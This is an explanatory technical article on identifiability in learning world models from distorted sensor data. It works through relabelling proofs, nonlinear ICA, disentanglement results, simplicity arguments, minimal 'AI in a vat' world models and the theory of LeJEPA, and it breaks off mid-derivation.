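# Learning world models from distorted sensor data: separating the environment from perception

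## The environment, the sensor and the learner

In machine learning, a world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, usually in response to the actions of an agent such as a robot. The agent almost never has direct access to its environment, so it relies on sensors such as cameras, microphones, touch pads and dials on its joints. Each reading depends on both the state of the world at that moment and how the sensor turns that state into numbers. Learning a world model from distorted sensor data means working out how the world behaves without knowing either of these at the start.

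Two older fields each address about half of this problem. System identification, a branch of control engineering, recovers a machine's laws of motion from its inputs and outputs, but often assumes that the outputs show the machine's condition directly or through a linear formula. Nonlinear independent component analysis, a branch of statistics, tries to undo an unknown distortion, but usually does little to model the effects of actions. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the two fields as complementary, with neither solving the joint problem.

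### An arm and a camera

For example, a robot arm with a shoulder joint and an elbow joint moves in a plane, and a fixed camera films it from above. The shoulder angle θ₁ and the elbow angle θ₂ specify the arm's pose.

The *state*, written s, consists of the facts about the world at one moment that determine what happens next. If the joints have stepper motors, which turn by a commanded angle and stop, then the two angles are the whole state. The *dynamics* f is the rule that gives the next state from the present state and the action a:

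s' = f(s, a)

For the stepper arm, f adds the action to the joint angles, so the action (10°, 0°) takes the arm from (30°, 45°) to (40°, 45°). If the motors apply a twisting force instead, the angles are no longer enough, because what the arm does next also depends on how fast it is already moving. Reacher, a standard simulated two-joint arm, works this way. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) lists its state as two joint angles, two joint velocities and two coordinates for the offset to a target. The physics of the arm determines what belongs in the state, regardless of what the camera can show.

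The *observation map* g, or "the sensor" for short, turns a state into a reading:

x = g(s)

For a 64 × 64 colour image, x is a list of 12,288 numbers. If the background and lighting stay the same, two angles determine all of them. The learner receives x and a, but not s, f or g.

The actions taken while the camera was recording could come from a skilled operator, a script or random motor commands. The *behaviour policy*, π(a | s), is the probability of taking action a in state s. Together with the environment, it determines which states and actions appear in the data.

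A *latent world model* has two learned parts. An encoder h turns readings into an internal state z, and a learned rule f̂ predicts how z changes under an action. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider ask two things of such a model before they call it faithful. Different states of the world must get different internal states. And two routes must agree: moving the arm and then encoding the new picture should give the same z as encoding the old picture and then applying f̂. With one picture per encoding, this reads

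f̂(h(g(s)), a) = h(g(f(s, a)))

Neither condition is enough alone. An encoder that outputs zero for every picture passes the test of the two routes because zero is easy to predict, but its output contains no information about the arm.

Not every "world model" fits this description. *World Models* (2026), a survey, finds no universally accepted definition, and the term is now applied to both planning modules and video generators that do not represent actions. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Simulation*, sort the field by the space in which prediction happens. A reconstruction model, such as those in the Dreamer series, compresses the picture into a small internal state, rolls that state forward and decodes it back into a picture, so training penalises errors in any visible detail, including background details such as wallpaper. A joint-embedding model has no decoder.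 It predicts the encoding of the next picture and compares this with the encoding of the picture that actually arrived. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, train one with just two terms, a prediction error and a penalty that rules out the constant encoder by keeping the encodings spread out in a bell-shaped distribution. A video generator predicts the frames themselves, as pixels or as compressed tokens, and need not have a compact state. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider exclude video generators from their definition as conceptually different.

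### How readings can mislead

A dial on the elbow that shows x = θ²/90 for angles between 0° and 90° reads 0, 10, 40 and 90 at 0°, 30°, 60° and 90°. This is an *invertible distortion*, which warps the state but loses no information. Anyone who knows the formula can recover the angle by taking a square root. Someone who doesn't know it sees equal commands of 30° change the reading by 10, 30 and 50. They can't tell whether the dial's markings are uneven or the motor turns further the more the elbow bends, because the readings would be the same either way. This ambiguity extends far beyond dials. A camera that shows the whole stepper arm is also an invertible distortion, but a much more complicated one. Theorists often assume an invertible g so that the warping is the only thing to undo.

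Suppose black cloth covers the arm, leaving only a small lamp on the hand visible, and both links have length 1. The lamp is at (1, 1) when the shoulder is at 0° and the elbow at 90°, and also when the shoulder is at 90° and the elbow at −90°. This is an example of *aliasing*, in which two or more different states give the same reading and cannot be distinguished from that reading alone. Turning the shoulder moves the lamp along the same path in both cases, but moving the elbow reveals the difference. Adding 90° to the elbow angle folds the first arm back on itself, with the lamp at (0, 0), but straightens the second, with the lamp at (0, 2). *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026), which concerns world models for computer screens, uses the term only for cases like the elbow movement, where the same action on the same screen leads to different outcomes because the hidden states differ. The wider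 sense is more useful when nobody yet knows which actions will matter.

Velocity is a common example of information that a single frame can lack. *Frozen in a Frame* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a still frame without motion blur depends only on the scene's pose. Unless the pose determines the velocity, no encoder can recover it from a single frame, however large the network.

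Sensors also make errors. Random error, such as the grain in a dim picture, differs from one frame to the next and averages out if the arm keeps still. Averaging does not remove systematic error. If someone knocks the camera's bracket 5° to one side, every picture shows the shoulder 5° off. A constant offset like this loses no information, so mathematically it is another invertible distortion, and it counts as an error only relative to a trusted calibration. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety failures, also includes missing and late readings. With several sensors, a late reading from one and a current reading from another can each be plausible but together describe a state that never existed.

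Finally, a dataset can be too narrow even if every reading is perfect. If the behaviour policy never bent the elbow past 60°, the data contain nothing about 120°, where a cable might snag. Wang and colleagues stress that such a gap can be hard to notice in a large dataset, because it concerns the consequences of actions. Ten thousand pictures of the arm at 30° are little help in predicting the effect of a command that was never given at that angle. Maes and colleagues accept data from any behaviour policy, skilled or exploratory, but only if the recordings "sufficiently cover the environment dynamics".

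### Three questions that people run together

A trained model can predict badly for several reasons that require different repairs. Blaming "the representation" does not identify which repair is needed.

Some work on planning from images assumes that each observation corresponds to just one state. *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations* (2026), which does not rely on this assumption, uses its usual name, the *block assumption*. A full picture of the stepper arm satisfies it, but the lamp does not, and neither does a still frame of a moving arm, which does not show velocity. Another sensor or a short run of frames can supply the missing information, since two pictures taken a known time apart allow an estimate of velocity.

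The data and the assumptions can leave more than one model possible, even when the sensor reading fully determines the state. The dial with θ²/90 contains the elbow angle completely, but an even motor with an uneven dial gives the same readings as an uneven motor with an even dial. More data of the same kind would not distinguish the two. That requires a further assumption, such as that the motor is even, or a different kind of data. The assumption can be hard to notice, for example when it is built into the network's architecture. In *The Loss Is Not Enough*, Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026) study contrastive learning, which trains an encoder to tell related pairs of readings from unrelated ones. They argue that when the pairs are too narrow for the training objective to determine the geometry of the state, the architecture has to do so.

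These two questions are independent. An engineer with the blueprints of the lamp arm knows f and g exactly but cannot tell from one position of the lamp which way the elbow bends.

Training may not find the right model even when the data single it out. In *Position*, a paper on the gap between theory and practice in self-supervised learning, Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025) note that theorems about which model the data single out generally assume infinite data and a learner that has fully optimized its objective. Actual training uses finite data and may stop before reaching that optimum. Even an invertible g, which preserves all information about the state, can be hard for a network to undo, as Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found in practice. A different objective, network or training schedule might fix that problem, but a different camera might not.

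### "Up to" what?

A model is *identifiable* when the data and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, state the strict version, which requires any two candidate models that give the same distribution of data to be the same model. They say this is rarely the right target, and give the example of a robot at a table with a red block and a blue block. One model stores the red block in its first slot and the blue block in its second, and another model does the reverse. If the second model also swaps which slot each push acts on, the two models always give the same predictions and decisions. Reizinger and colleagues give a more everyday example, in which describing a colour by its hue, saturation and brightness instead of its red, green and blue values leaves the picture unchanged.

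A *relabelling* is an invertible change of the state's coordinates, with the dynamics and the observation map adjusted so that every prediction stays the same. The usual claim is that a model is identifiable *up to* some class of relabellings, meaning that any two models that fit the data differ by at most a relabelling in that class.

The map from the true state to the learned one is T(s) = h(g(s)). *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) adopts the definition that the encoder identifies the state up to a class of changes if T belongs to that class. Some classes are much stricter than others. If the learned coordinates for the arm are (−2θ₂, θ₁/2), they match the true ones up to order and scale. If they are (θ₁ + θ₂, θ₁ − θ₂), they match up to an affine change, which is an invertible linear mix plus perhaps a constant. No information is lost, but neither coordinate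 is the elbow angle. If they are (θ₁, θ₂²/90), each joint keeps its own coordinate, but the second is a nonlinear function of its joint's angle.

The dynamics have to change in step. Suppose that s' = As + Ba for some matrices A and B, and that the learned state is z = Qs, where Q is a rotation or a reflection. Then s = Qᵀz, and multiplying the law by Q gives

z' = QAQᵀz + QBa

This rule is the original law written in rotated coordinates. In their work on controlled models, Zhang and colleagues treat recovering z = Qs and recovering this rule as separate problems, because a learner can recover z without recovering the rule.

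How much freedom is harmless depends on what the model is for. The planner of Maes and colleagues searches for actions whose predicted encoding is as close as possible to the encoding of a goal picture. A rotation preserves every distance, so it doesn't affect the planner's choices, but the curved dial does. If the goal is an elbow angle of 60°, then 30° and 90° are equally far from it. In the dial's coordinates, however, the goal is at 40 and the two angles are at 10 and 90, which are 30 and 50 away. A planner using those coordinates will choose 30° over 90°, even though its predictions are correct.

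In a simulator the true state is available, so one can measure how much of it the encoder kept. The usual recovery score is R², which *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (2026) defines as the proportion of variance in a block of the true state that the learned representation can explain. In practice one freezes the encoder, fits a simple regression (a *probe*) from z to s on part of the data, and computes on the rest

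R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

An R² of 1 means full recovery, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. On fresh data the score can also fall below 0. For example, if the true elbow angles are 0°, 30°, 60° and 90°, their squared deviations from the mean of 45° add up to 4,500. A probe that misses each angle by 10° has squared errors that add up to 400, so it scores 1 − 400/4,500, or 0.91. The curved dial shows the same angles as 0, 10, 40 and 90. The best linear probe on these readings scores 0.92, almost the same, although the dial lost no information. A probe that can take square roots scores 1. An R² therefore means little unless the reader knows whether the probe was linear. Joshi and colleagues also note that a linear probe cannot distinguish a representation with one coordinate per joint from one that mixes the joints together.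 R² also does not measure the quality of f̂.

### Why keep the two apart

A learner that only has to predict one sensor in an unchanging world can use a single rule to predict the next reading from the current one and the command, without modeling the environment and the sensor separately. For the elbow and its curved dial, that rule is x' = (√x + a/√90)², where x is the current reading and a is the command in degrees. The rule is awkward but predicts perfectly. If a technician then swaps in an evenly marked dial, the rule fails, even though the motor has not changed. At a reading of 30, a command of 30° now leads to a reading of 60, but the rule predicts about 75. A learner with separate models of the arm and the dial could keep its model of the arm and relearn only the dial.

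The environment can also change while the sensor stays the same. If someone fits a gearbox that halves every turn, f is out of date but the dial works as well as before. Wang and colleagues' survey of safety failures lists both kinds of change, in a scene's appearance and in its physics, among those that can happen after data collection ends. If the learner has a single fused rule, either change can make the readings stop fitting it, and the learner cannot tell from the rule which part to replace.

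Kori and Russo define utility over actions and states. If the robot's goal is to get the red block into the goal region, a picture of the block there is at best evidence that it has succeeded. Many current systems nevertheless take their goals as pictures. Zhang and colleagues show in their paper on still frames that such pictures leave out speed. A goal picture of the arm at its target matches equally well an arm at rest there and an arm swinging through at full speed, so a planner that scores only the match gives no higher score for stopping. A printed photograph of the finished job, held in front of the lens, would score well too.

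## Why many pairs of environment and sensor fit the same data

Two explanations fit the readings from the elbow's curved dial equally well. More generally, every pair of environment and sensor has alternatives that fit the same readings just as well, and the proof takes a few lines.

### The relabelling proof

Suppose the true dynamics are s' = f(s, a) and the true sensor is x = g(s). Choose any invertible function φ and give every state s the new name z = φ(s). The inverse φ⁻¹ turns each new name back into the old one. Now define a rival pair:

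f̃(z, a) = φ(f(φ⁻¹(z), a))

g̃(z) = g(φ⁻¹(z))

The rival dynamics, φ∘f∘φ⁻¹, translate z back to s, apply the true law f, and translate the result forward again. The rival sensor, g∘φ⁻¹, translates z back to s and applies the true sensor g.

Start the rival at z₀ = φ(s₀). If zₜ = φ(sₜ) at some step, then the same action gives

zₜ₊₁ = φ(f(φ⁻¹(φ(sₜ)), aₜ)) = φ(f(sₜ, aₜ)) = φ(sₜ₊₁)

so the match carries over to the next step, and from there to every later one. The readings therefore agree too:

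g̃(zₜ) = g(φ⁻¹(φ(sₜ))) = g(sₜ) = xₜ

The argument holds for any f and g, even if the sensor loses information. It also holds if the dynamics are stochastic. The rival environment then moves from φ(s) to φ(s') with the same probability that the original moves from s to s'.

For example, take a cart on a straight track. A push a moves it by exactly a, so s' = s + a, but its position gauge shows x = s³. Three unit pushes from 0 put the cart at 1, 2 and 3, and the gauge shows 1, 8 and 27. Now choose φ(s) = s³. The rival model is

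z' = (∛z + a)³, x = z

In this model the gauge is perfect, but successive unit pushes move the cart by 1, 7 and 19. The gauge again shows 1, 8 and 27. Other models fall between these two. If the cart stays to the right of 0, φ(s) = s^1.5 puts it at 1, 2.83 and 5.20, and a gauge that squares the position shows the same three numbers.

Experimenting does not by itself allow a learner to separate the true pair from its relabellings. In both models, a push of −1 at a reading of 27 leads to 8, and a push of 2 at a reading of 1 leads to 27. The proof covers every action sequence, including those nobody has tried and those in which the learner picks actions in response to the readings, since identical readings lead to identical choices. Acting does rule out many other models. For example, a model in which every push adds 7 to the gauge reading fits the step from 1 to 8 but fails on the next push.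 The assumption that equal pushes always have equal effects would help a great deal, but the learner has to start with it because it cannot be derived from the gauge readings.

The function φ does not have to be smooth, either. It could swap positions 2 and 5 and leave the others unchanged. Unit pushes would then take the cart through 1, 5, 3, 4, 2 and 6, and the gauge would show 8 at "5" and 125 at "2". This model is implausible, but it makes no wrong predictions. A cart with ten stops has 10! = 3,628,800 relabellings.

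### The same problem without actions

Statisticians studied a static version of this problem, with no time or actions, long before anyone trained world models. The learner has readings x = g(s), each from a freshly drawn state s, and tries to recover the states from the distribution of the readings.

*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) describes this problem in factor analysis, where the data x are a linear mix of independent bell-curve factors of equal variance. Rotating these factors doesn't change their joint distribution, so one can rotate them, apply the opposite rotation to the mixing matrix, and leave the distribution of the data unchanged. The paper also gives a smaller example, in which a computer draws a number from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ and prints "heads" if the number is not negative.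 The chance of heads depends only on μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 therefore gives the same chance of heads as a mean of 10 with a standard deviation of 20, and no number of tosses can distinguish the two.

If the mix is linear and the factors are independent and do not follow bell curves, the rotational symmetry disappears, and independent component analysis can recover the factors up to order and scale. Hyvarinen and Pajunen (1999) showed in *Nonlinear independent component analysis* that independence is not enough for curved mixes. If nothing limits the mixing function, there are always infinitely many solutions, and they showed how to construct whole families of them.

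The construction turns two readings, x₁ and x₂, into two independent "sources". The first is simply x₁. The second is the rank of x₂ among all cases with the same value of x₁, expressed as a fraction between 0 and 1. These ranks spread evenly over that range whatever x₁ is, so the rank is independent of x₁. Together, x₁ and the rank determine x₂, so no information is lost.

Suppose s₁ and s₂ are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the sensors show x₁ = s₁ and x₂ = s₁ + s₂. If the procedure starts from x₁, the rank of x₂ among cases with the same x₁ is s₂, so it happens to recover the true sources. But starting from x₂ is just as legitimate. Take a case where s₁ = 0.2 and s₂ = 0.6, so x₂ = 0.8. Among all cases with x₂ = 0.8, s₁ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.8, so 0.2 has rank 0.25. The procedure then returns sources of 0.8 and 0.25 instead of 0.2 and 0.6.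 Both answers consist of independent sources and reproduce all the data.

Linear analysis would have resolved this case, because the true mix is linear and the wrong answer needs a ratio. The ambiguity arises from allowing arbitrary nonlinear functions. In *Publications*, his annotated list of papers, Hyvärinen notes that the 1999 article also proposed an identifiable version that strongly restricts the nonlinearity. A later paper, *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, takes the same approach and proves that conformal maps, which may bend space but preserve angles at every point, are identifiable.

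Machine-learning researchers took up the question again under the name of disentanglement. A representation is disentangled if changing one factor of the world, such as an object's size, changes only one learned coordinate. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that data alone cannot guarantee this. They showed that, for a state with at least two independent coordinates, infinitely many invertible functions leave the distribution of states unchanged but make every new coordinate depend on every old one.

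One way to build such a function is to convert each coordinate to a bell-curve score, rotate the scores and convert back. Take two independent factors spread evenly between 0 and 1, with values 0.50 and 0.84. Their bell-curve scores are about 0 and 1. A rotation by 45° gives −0.71 and 0.71, which convert back to 0.24 and 0.76. If only the second factor drops to 0.50, both new coordinates become 0.50. Across the whole dataset, the new coordinates are independent and evenly spread, like the old ones. Requiring the learned state to have the correct distribution therefore doesn't rule out the new coordinates.

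The theorem needs at least two coordinates, but the cart has only one, its position. If we know that the cart's positions are spread evenly between 0 and 3 and that the gauge reading rises with position, we can recover each position from the rank of its reading. With two or more coordinates, a rotation can mix them, so ranking the readings is no longer enough.

Locatello and colleagues also tested whether the methods of the time did better in practice than the theorem guarantees. They used six variants of the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a few numbers and reconstructs it from them, while a penalty pulls those numbers towards a chosen distribution. They trained each variant at six penalty strengths with 50 random seeds on seven datasets, for a total of 12,600 models. The datasets contained pictures with known factors, and one used backgrounds from Munch's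 *The Scream*. All the models had the same network architecture and compressed each picture into ten numbers.

Random seeds and penalty settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. The researchers found no reliable way to identify good models without access to the true factors, even when they reused settings that had worked on another dataset. They also found no evidence that more disentangled representations reduce the number of examples needed to learn later tasks.

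The theorem alone does not predict this outcome, because it is about arbitrary data. Locatello and colleagues point out that real data may have structure that a suitable learner could exploit. In the experiment, the preferences built into these six methods were not enough to succeed reliably. We would expect results to vary across seeds if the objective does not determine the answer, but they could also vary because training sometimes gets stuck. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) attributes the non-identifiability of these earlier models to priors that do not depend on any other observed variable, such as the time of the reading. One remedy, covered in the next section, is to use the order of the readings in time.

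### Two extreme splits

The relabelling proof allows a modeller to move content between the environment and the sensor, and it is instructive to move all of it.

If g is invertible, g itself can serve as φ. The state is then the sensor reading, the dynamics are g∘f∘g⁻¹, and the sensor is the identity, which passes the state on unchanged. For the arm and its camera, each state is a picture of 12,288 numbers, and the dynamics map each picture to the next. If the lens bends straight lines near the edge of the frame, in this model the objects themselves bend when they move there.

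This works only if the current reading contains everything that matters for the next one, which is not true for the lamp on the arm's hand.

At the opposite extreme, the environment only stores past actions. After three unit pushes, the cart's state is the list (1, 1, 1), and each new action is added to the end. The "sensor" reads the list, adds up the pushes and cubes the sum, which gives 27. The sensor therefore contains all the mechanics of the cart. In a world with chance events, the list must also include past readings. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, prove that such a complete history always works as the state of a world model. They compare it to Funes, the Borges character who cannot forget anything.

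The lists (1, 1, 1), (2, 1) and (3) all correspond to the same cart position, so the list is not a relabelling of the position. The pairs that fit the data therefore include all the relabellings and many others.

### Does the simplest description win?

These models can be criticized as needlessly complicated, so a learner that prefers simple explanations might seem unlikely to choose them.

The standard way to make this precise is Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. Let m be the merged rule, which takes a starting state and a sequence of actions and gives the readings without distinguishing environment from sensor. Anyone who has f and g can produce m by adding a short wrapper that applies f once for each action and then applies g. Hence

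K(m) ≤ K(f, g) + c

where c is the length of the wrapper. It stays the same however elaborate the environment is.

This bound also applies to the extreme splits. Adding one fixed instruction, such as "let the state be the list of actions and let m be the sensor", turns a program for m into a pair of "environment" and "sensor". A preference for short programs can therefore penalise the action-list world by at most a constant, even if f describes a whole factory.

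This gives an upper bound on the penalty but doesn't show that the merged description is shorter. For the cart, the separate description seems to be shorter, because it needs only an addition and a cube, while the rule for growing steps also needs a cube root. But the difference is tiny. Changing the programming language changes all complexities by at most a constant, which is enough to reverse a difference this small.

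Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, made a very similar argument about people. They describe a person by a reward function, which encodes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into behaviour, well or badly. An observer sees only the behaviour. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the same reasoning would apply to physics, where one splits the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions. The three problems line up like this:

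| What one observes | Intended split | One extreme | Another extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings under each action sequence | Dynamics and sensor | Laws about readings, with an identity sensor | A list of past actions, with a sensor that computes everything |
| A person's behaviour | Planner and reward | A planner that always outputs this behaviour, with zero reward | A planner that grabs the most immediate reward, with a reward for doing exactly what the person does |
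| The history of the universe | Laws and initial conditions | An empty start, with a law that lists every event | The whole history as the start, with a law that does nothing |

Mindermann and Armstrong first show that the degenerate pairs are at most a constant more complex than the simplest pair that fits, which is the same kind of bound as the one above. They then argue, without claiming a proof, that the *reasonable* pair is a good deal more complex than this minimum. It has to include how strongly each bias affects a person in each situation, for example that an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgments about what counts as a bias also vary between cultures, and even within one person. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they plan, which observation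 alone cannot supply.

Kokotajlo accepts the bound but disputes the second step. The intended pair may be very complex and still be the *shortest* way to generate the behaviour. If it is, the degenerate pairs contain it and are slightly longer. For example, the planner that "always outputs this behaviour" would consist of the real planner and the real reward plus a wrapper. Kokotajlo argues only that the paper does not rule this out, and he suspects that simplicity is insufficient for other reasons.

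Armstrong answered that the intended pair determines both the behaviour and a detailed account of the person's biases. Unless that account is easy to compute from the behaviour, the intended pair has to be longer. He also pointed to a result in the paper that does not depend on this question. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner pursue the opposite of its reward leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the pair's length, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from what the person wants to avoid.

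For environments and sensors, I think Kokotajlo's objection is the stronger one on the second step, because the shortest program that predicts thousands of pictures of a robot arm probably uses joint angles and the geometry of projection. Sign reversal also applies here, but it is much less worrying, since a cart with s' = s − a and a gauge with x = −s³ is the old cart with its track numbered from the other end. Even so, we can't rely much on one program being shorter than another by a constant, since the constant depends on the programming language.

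### One environment, many sensors

The picture changes when several sensors observe the same environment. Suppose that the environment takes 100 bits to describe and each sensor takes 20. These numbers are only for illustration. With one sensor, the separate description takes 120 bits and the merged one takes about the same. With ten sensors, describing the environment once and each sensor once takes

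100 + 10 × 20 = 300 bits

while ten merged models, each with its own copy of the environment, take

10 × (100 + 20) = 1,200 bits

Each additional sensor widens the gap between the separate and merged descriptions by 100 bits, so the gap soon exceeds any fixed constant. With several sensors, the split also matters in practice, because a learner that has already described the environment has much less left to find out. An eleventh sensor adds 20 bits to the separate description, compared with 120 bits for a new merged model.

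The same reasoning works for a sensor that moves between environments. Describing one camera and ten environments separately takes 1,020 bits, compared with 1,200 for a merged description of each camera-environment pair. For all hundred combinations of ten environments and ten sensors, separate descriptions take 1,200 bits in total and merged ones take 12,000.

A modeller doesn't have to write out all ten merged models in full. They could keep the merged model for one sensor and add translations from its readings to those of the other nine. Or they could leave the environment as a list of actions and have all ten sensors call the same subroutine to work out where the cart is. Either description could come close to 300 bits, but any description that short needs something like a 100-bit block that all the sensors share, plus smaller blocks for individual sensors. Calling the shared block "part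 of the sensor" doesn't change what it contains, and it is still the block to keep when a sensor breaks.

Having many sensors still doesn't fix the coordinates. Applying φ to the environment and replacing each sensor gₖ with gₖ∘φ⁻¹ leaves every reading unchanged, so the proof works for all ten sensors at once. Suppose the cart gets a tape measure that reads x = s. The growing-steps model still fits the data if the tape reads ∛z. Its gauge then reads z exactly, while its tape compresses long distances, so its sensors can no longer all be the identity. The savings from using several sensors also depend on the learner knowing, or correctly guessing, that the ten streams of readings come from the same environment.

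### The AI in the vat

Rosas and colleagues treat the existence of many equivalent models as an opportunity. They want to test AI agents in simulated environments before deployment, but accurate simulations take a lot of computation. Their paper's title refers to the philosophers' brain in a vat, which receives plausible signals from a computer and may be unable to tell that it has no body. An AI agent in a simulation is in a similar position, because it only deals with an *interface*. They define this as the probability of each sequence of outcomes given each sequence of actions.

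A *world model* here is any process that can generate the interface through a series of states and meets two conditions. First, the current state and action must be enough to determine the probabilities of the current outcome, without any other information from the past. Second, future actions must not influence earlier states. Many world models usually meet both conditions for the same interface, and a designer can choose among them.

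A robot draws cards from a shuffled deck and sees only whether each card is red or black. It can also put all the cards back and reshuffle. A physical model tracks the order of the cards, and a full deck has 52! possible orders, or about 8 × 10⁶⁷. Another model tracks only how many red and black cards are left. Each count runs from 0 to 26, so this model has 27 × 27 = 729 states. With 13 red and 7 black cards left, the next card is red with probability 65%, and knowing the order of the colours already drawn would not improve that prediction. The robot therefore cannot distinguish the two models from its actions and observations.

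Rosas and colleagues examine how far one can shrink a world model without changing its interface. The standard method is *bisimulation*, which merges states that give the same outcome probabilities and lead to the same merged states with the same probabilities. In the physical deck, it merges orders that differ in suit or number but not in colour. It can merge no further, because two decks with different sequences of colours will eventually give different readings. That leaves about 5 × 10¹⁴ colour sequences for a full deck alone, far more than 729. So merging states until no more can be merged does not always produce the smallest model.

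There is a canonical answer for a narrower class, the *predictive* world models. A world model is predictive if its state contains no information about future outcomes beyond what past actions and outcomes provide. The card counts meet this condition, but the order of the deck does not, because it determines the next card before anyone has seen it. Rosas and colleagues prove that bisimulation reduces every predictive model of an interface to the same minimal one, the *ε-transducer*. One can also build the ε-transducer directly by grouping histories that give the same predictions for every future course of action.

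For the cart, this puts (1, 1, 1), (2, 1) and (3) in the same group, because any future pushes will produce the same readings after each of them. The groups correspond exactly to positions on the track. This improves on the action list because it uses the interface alone to recover the states and how pushes connect them. But the result is unique only up to renaming the states. The even-steps cart and the growing-steps cart have the same ε-transducer, so it can't determine how the gauge is marked.

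One possible response is that the question of which model is true should remain open. If two models agree on every outcome of every action, perhaps they are equally good and the question is pointless. For an agent that will only ever have this interface, it is hard to see what evidence could favour one over the other. Agreement on outcomes is also all a tester needs to build a convincing sandbox.

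But equivalent models can differ in other useful ways. Rosas and colleagues find that no single world model is best for every purpose. Some use less memory, others show what an agent could learn, and only some can run backwards to trace how a bad outcome came about. Allowing negative "probabilities" makes some models even smaller, but then nobody can sample their states or easily interpret them.

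A more serious problem is that the equivalence holds only for the current interface. Suppose the card robot gets a better camera that can also see suits. The physical model can keep its environment and needs only a new sensor, but the model with 729 states doesn't represent suits, so it has to be rebuilt. Until the upgrade, nothing in the robot's data favoured the larger model. With hindsight, the comparison should have included suits from the start, but a designer who doesn't know which sensors will come later has to guess what they might reveal.

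## When watching alone is enough

A test that looks only at how often each reading occurs cannot detect a rotation of bell-curve scores. But readings also arrive in order, and an assumption about how the state changes from one reading to the next can remove much of the remaining ambiguity, even for a learner that never acts. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove that in one kind of world such an assumption leaves only a rotation undetermined. Their theorem builds on remedies for this ambiguity that date back to the early 2000s.

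### Changing conditions and different speeds

Suppose two independent Gaussian factors, s₁ and s₂, have variances of 4 and 1 by day and of 1 and 4 by night. Rotating them by 45° gives the mixtures (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2. The mixtures are uncorrelated over day and night together, but their correlation is 0.6 by day and −0.6 by night. The true factors are uncorrelated in both periods, so a learner that knows the time can reject the mixtures. In 2016, Hyvärinen and Morioka used such changes in statistics to make nonlinear independent component analysis identifiable.

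Factors whose statistics never change can still vary at different speeds. Suppose both factors have variance 1, and the correlation between consecutive values is 0.9 for s₁ and 0.5 for s₂. The 45° mixtures are uncorrelated at any one moment, but each has a correlation of (0.9 − 0.5)/2 = 0.2 with the next value of the other, which is a clue that they are mixtures. If the correlation between consecutive values were 0.9 for both factors, this clue would disappear.

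Wiskott and Sejnowski introduced slow feature analysis in 2002. It looks for functions of the readings that vary as slowly as possible while keeping a fixed variance. In 2014 Sprekeler, Zito and Wiskott extended it to nonlinear mixtures. Their method extracts the slowest factor, removes every nonlinear function of it from the data, and repeats. If the factors are independent and vary at different speeds, this recovers each one up to a warp that preserves order, like the elbow's curved dial. Klindt and colleagues note that errors build up with each round and put the practical limit at about six factors.

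*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* brought several such remedies into one framework. The learner observes an extra variable u along with each reading, such as the time, an earlier reading or a class label. Given u, the factors must be independent,

p(s | u) = p(s₁ | u) · p(s₂ | u) · …

and each must follow a distribution from the exponential family, which includes the bell curve. In the day-and-night example, u is the hour. Knowing it would not help if the factors behaved the same way at all hours, so the theorems also require u to make enough of a difference. Under suitable conditions, according to the review in *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (2022), the learner can then recover the factors up to a linear transformation. Nobody even has to record u in a later version that Manring and Huang (2026), in *Kinks vs. Smoothness*,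 describe, which infers it with a hidden Markov model, a model of an unseen condition that switches over time.

### A Gaussian world seen in pairs

Klindt and colleagues study LeJEPA, a joint-embedding method that Balestriero and LeCun published in 2025. LeJEPA trains on pairs of related readings, such as two nearby frames of a video, without actions or labels. Each pair comes from two underlying states, s and s', both with N coordinates.

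The theory starts with a class of worlds that meet three conditions. The coordinates are independent and change independently of one another. The states have the same distribution in both halves of the pair. And each coordinate changes by a fixed rule plus noise that does not depend on where the coordinate is:

s'ᵢ = mᵢ(sᵢ) + ηᵢ

The main theorem concerns one member of this class, the *Gaussian world*. Every coordinate follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and

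s' = ρs + √(1 − ρ²) η

where η is bell-curve noise with variance 1, and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the same for all coordinates. With ρ = 0.9, a coordinate at 2 moves to 1.8 on average, give or take about 0.44. The pull towards zero reduces the variance to 0.81 and the noise adds back 0.19, so the distribution stays the same.

The sensor g can be very nonlinear, provided that the encoder h is flexible enough to undo it. Writing T(s) = h(g(s)) as before, the learner minimizes

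E‖T(s') − T(s)‖², subject to T(s) having the same bell-curve distribution as s

The distance term gives paired readings similar embeddings, and the distribution requirement rules out the constant encoder. In practice, a penalty enforces this requirement only roughly. Maes and colleagues, who use the same penalty in their world model, project the embeddings onto 1,024 random directions and test whether the values along each one follow a standard bell curve. This works because a distribution whose projection onto every direction is a standard bell curve must itself be a standard multidimensional bell curve.

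### Why distortion costs correlation

Each output of the encoder has mean 0 and variance 1, so expanding the square gives

E‖T(s') − T(s)‖² = 2N − 2 Σᵢ E[Tᵢ(s') Tᵢ(s)]

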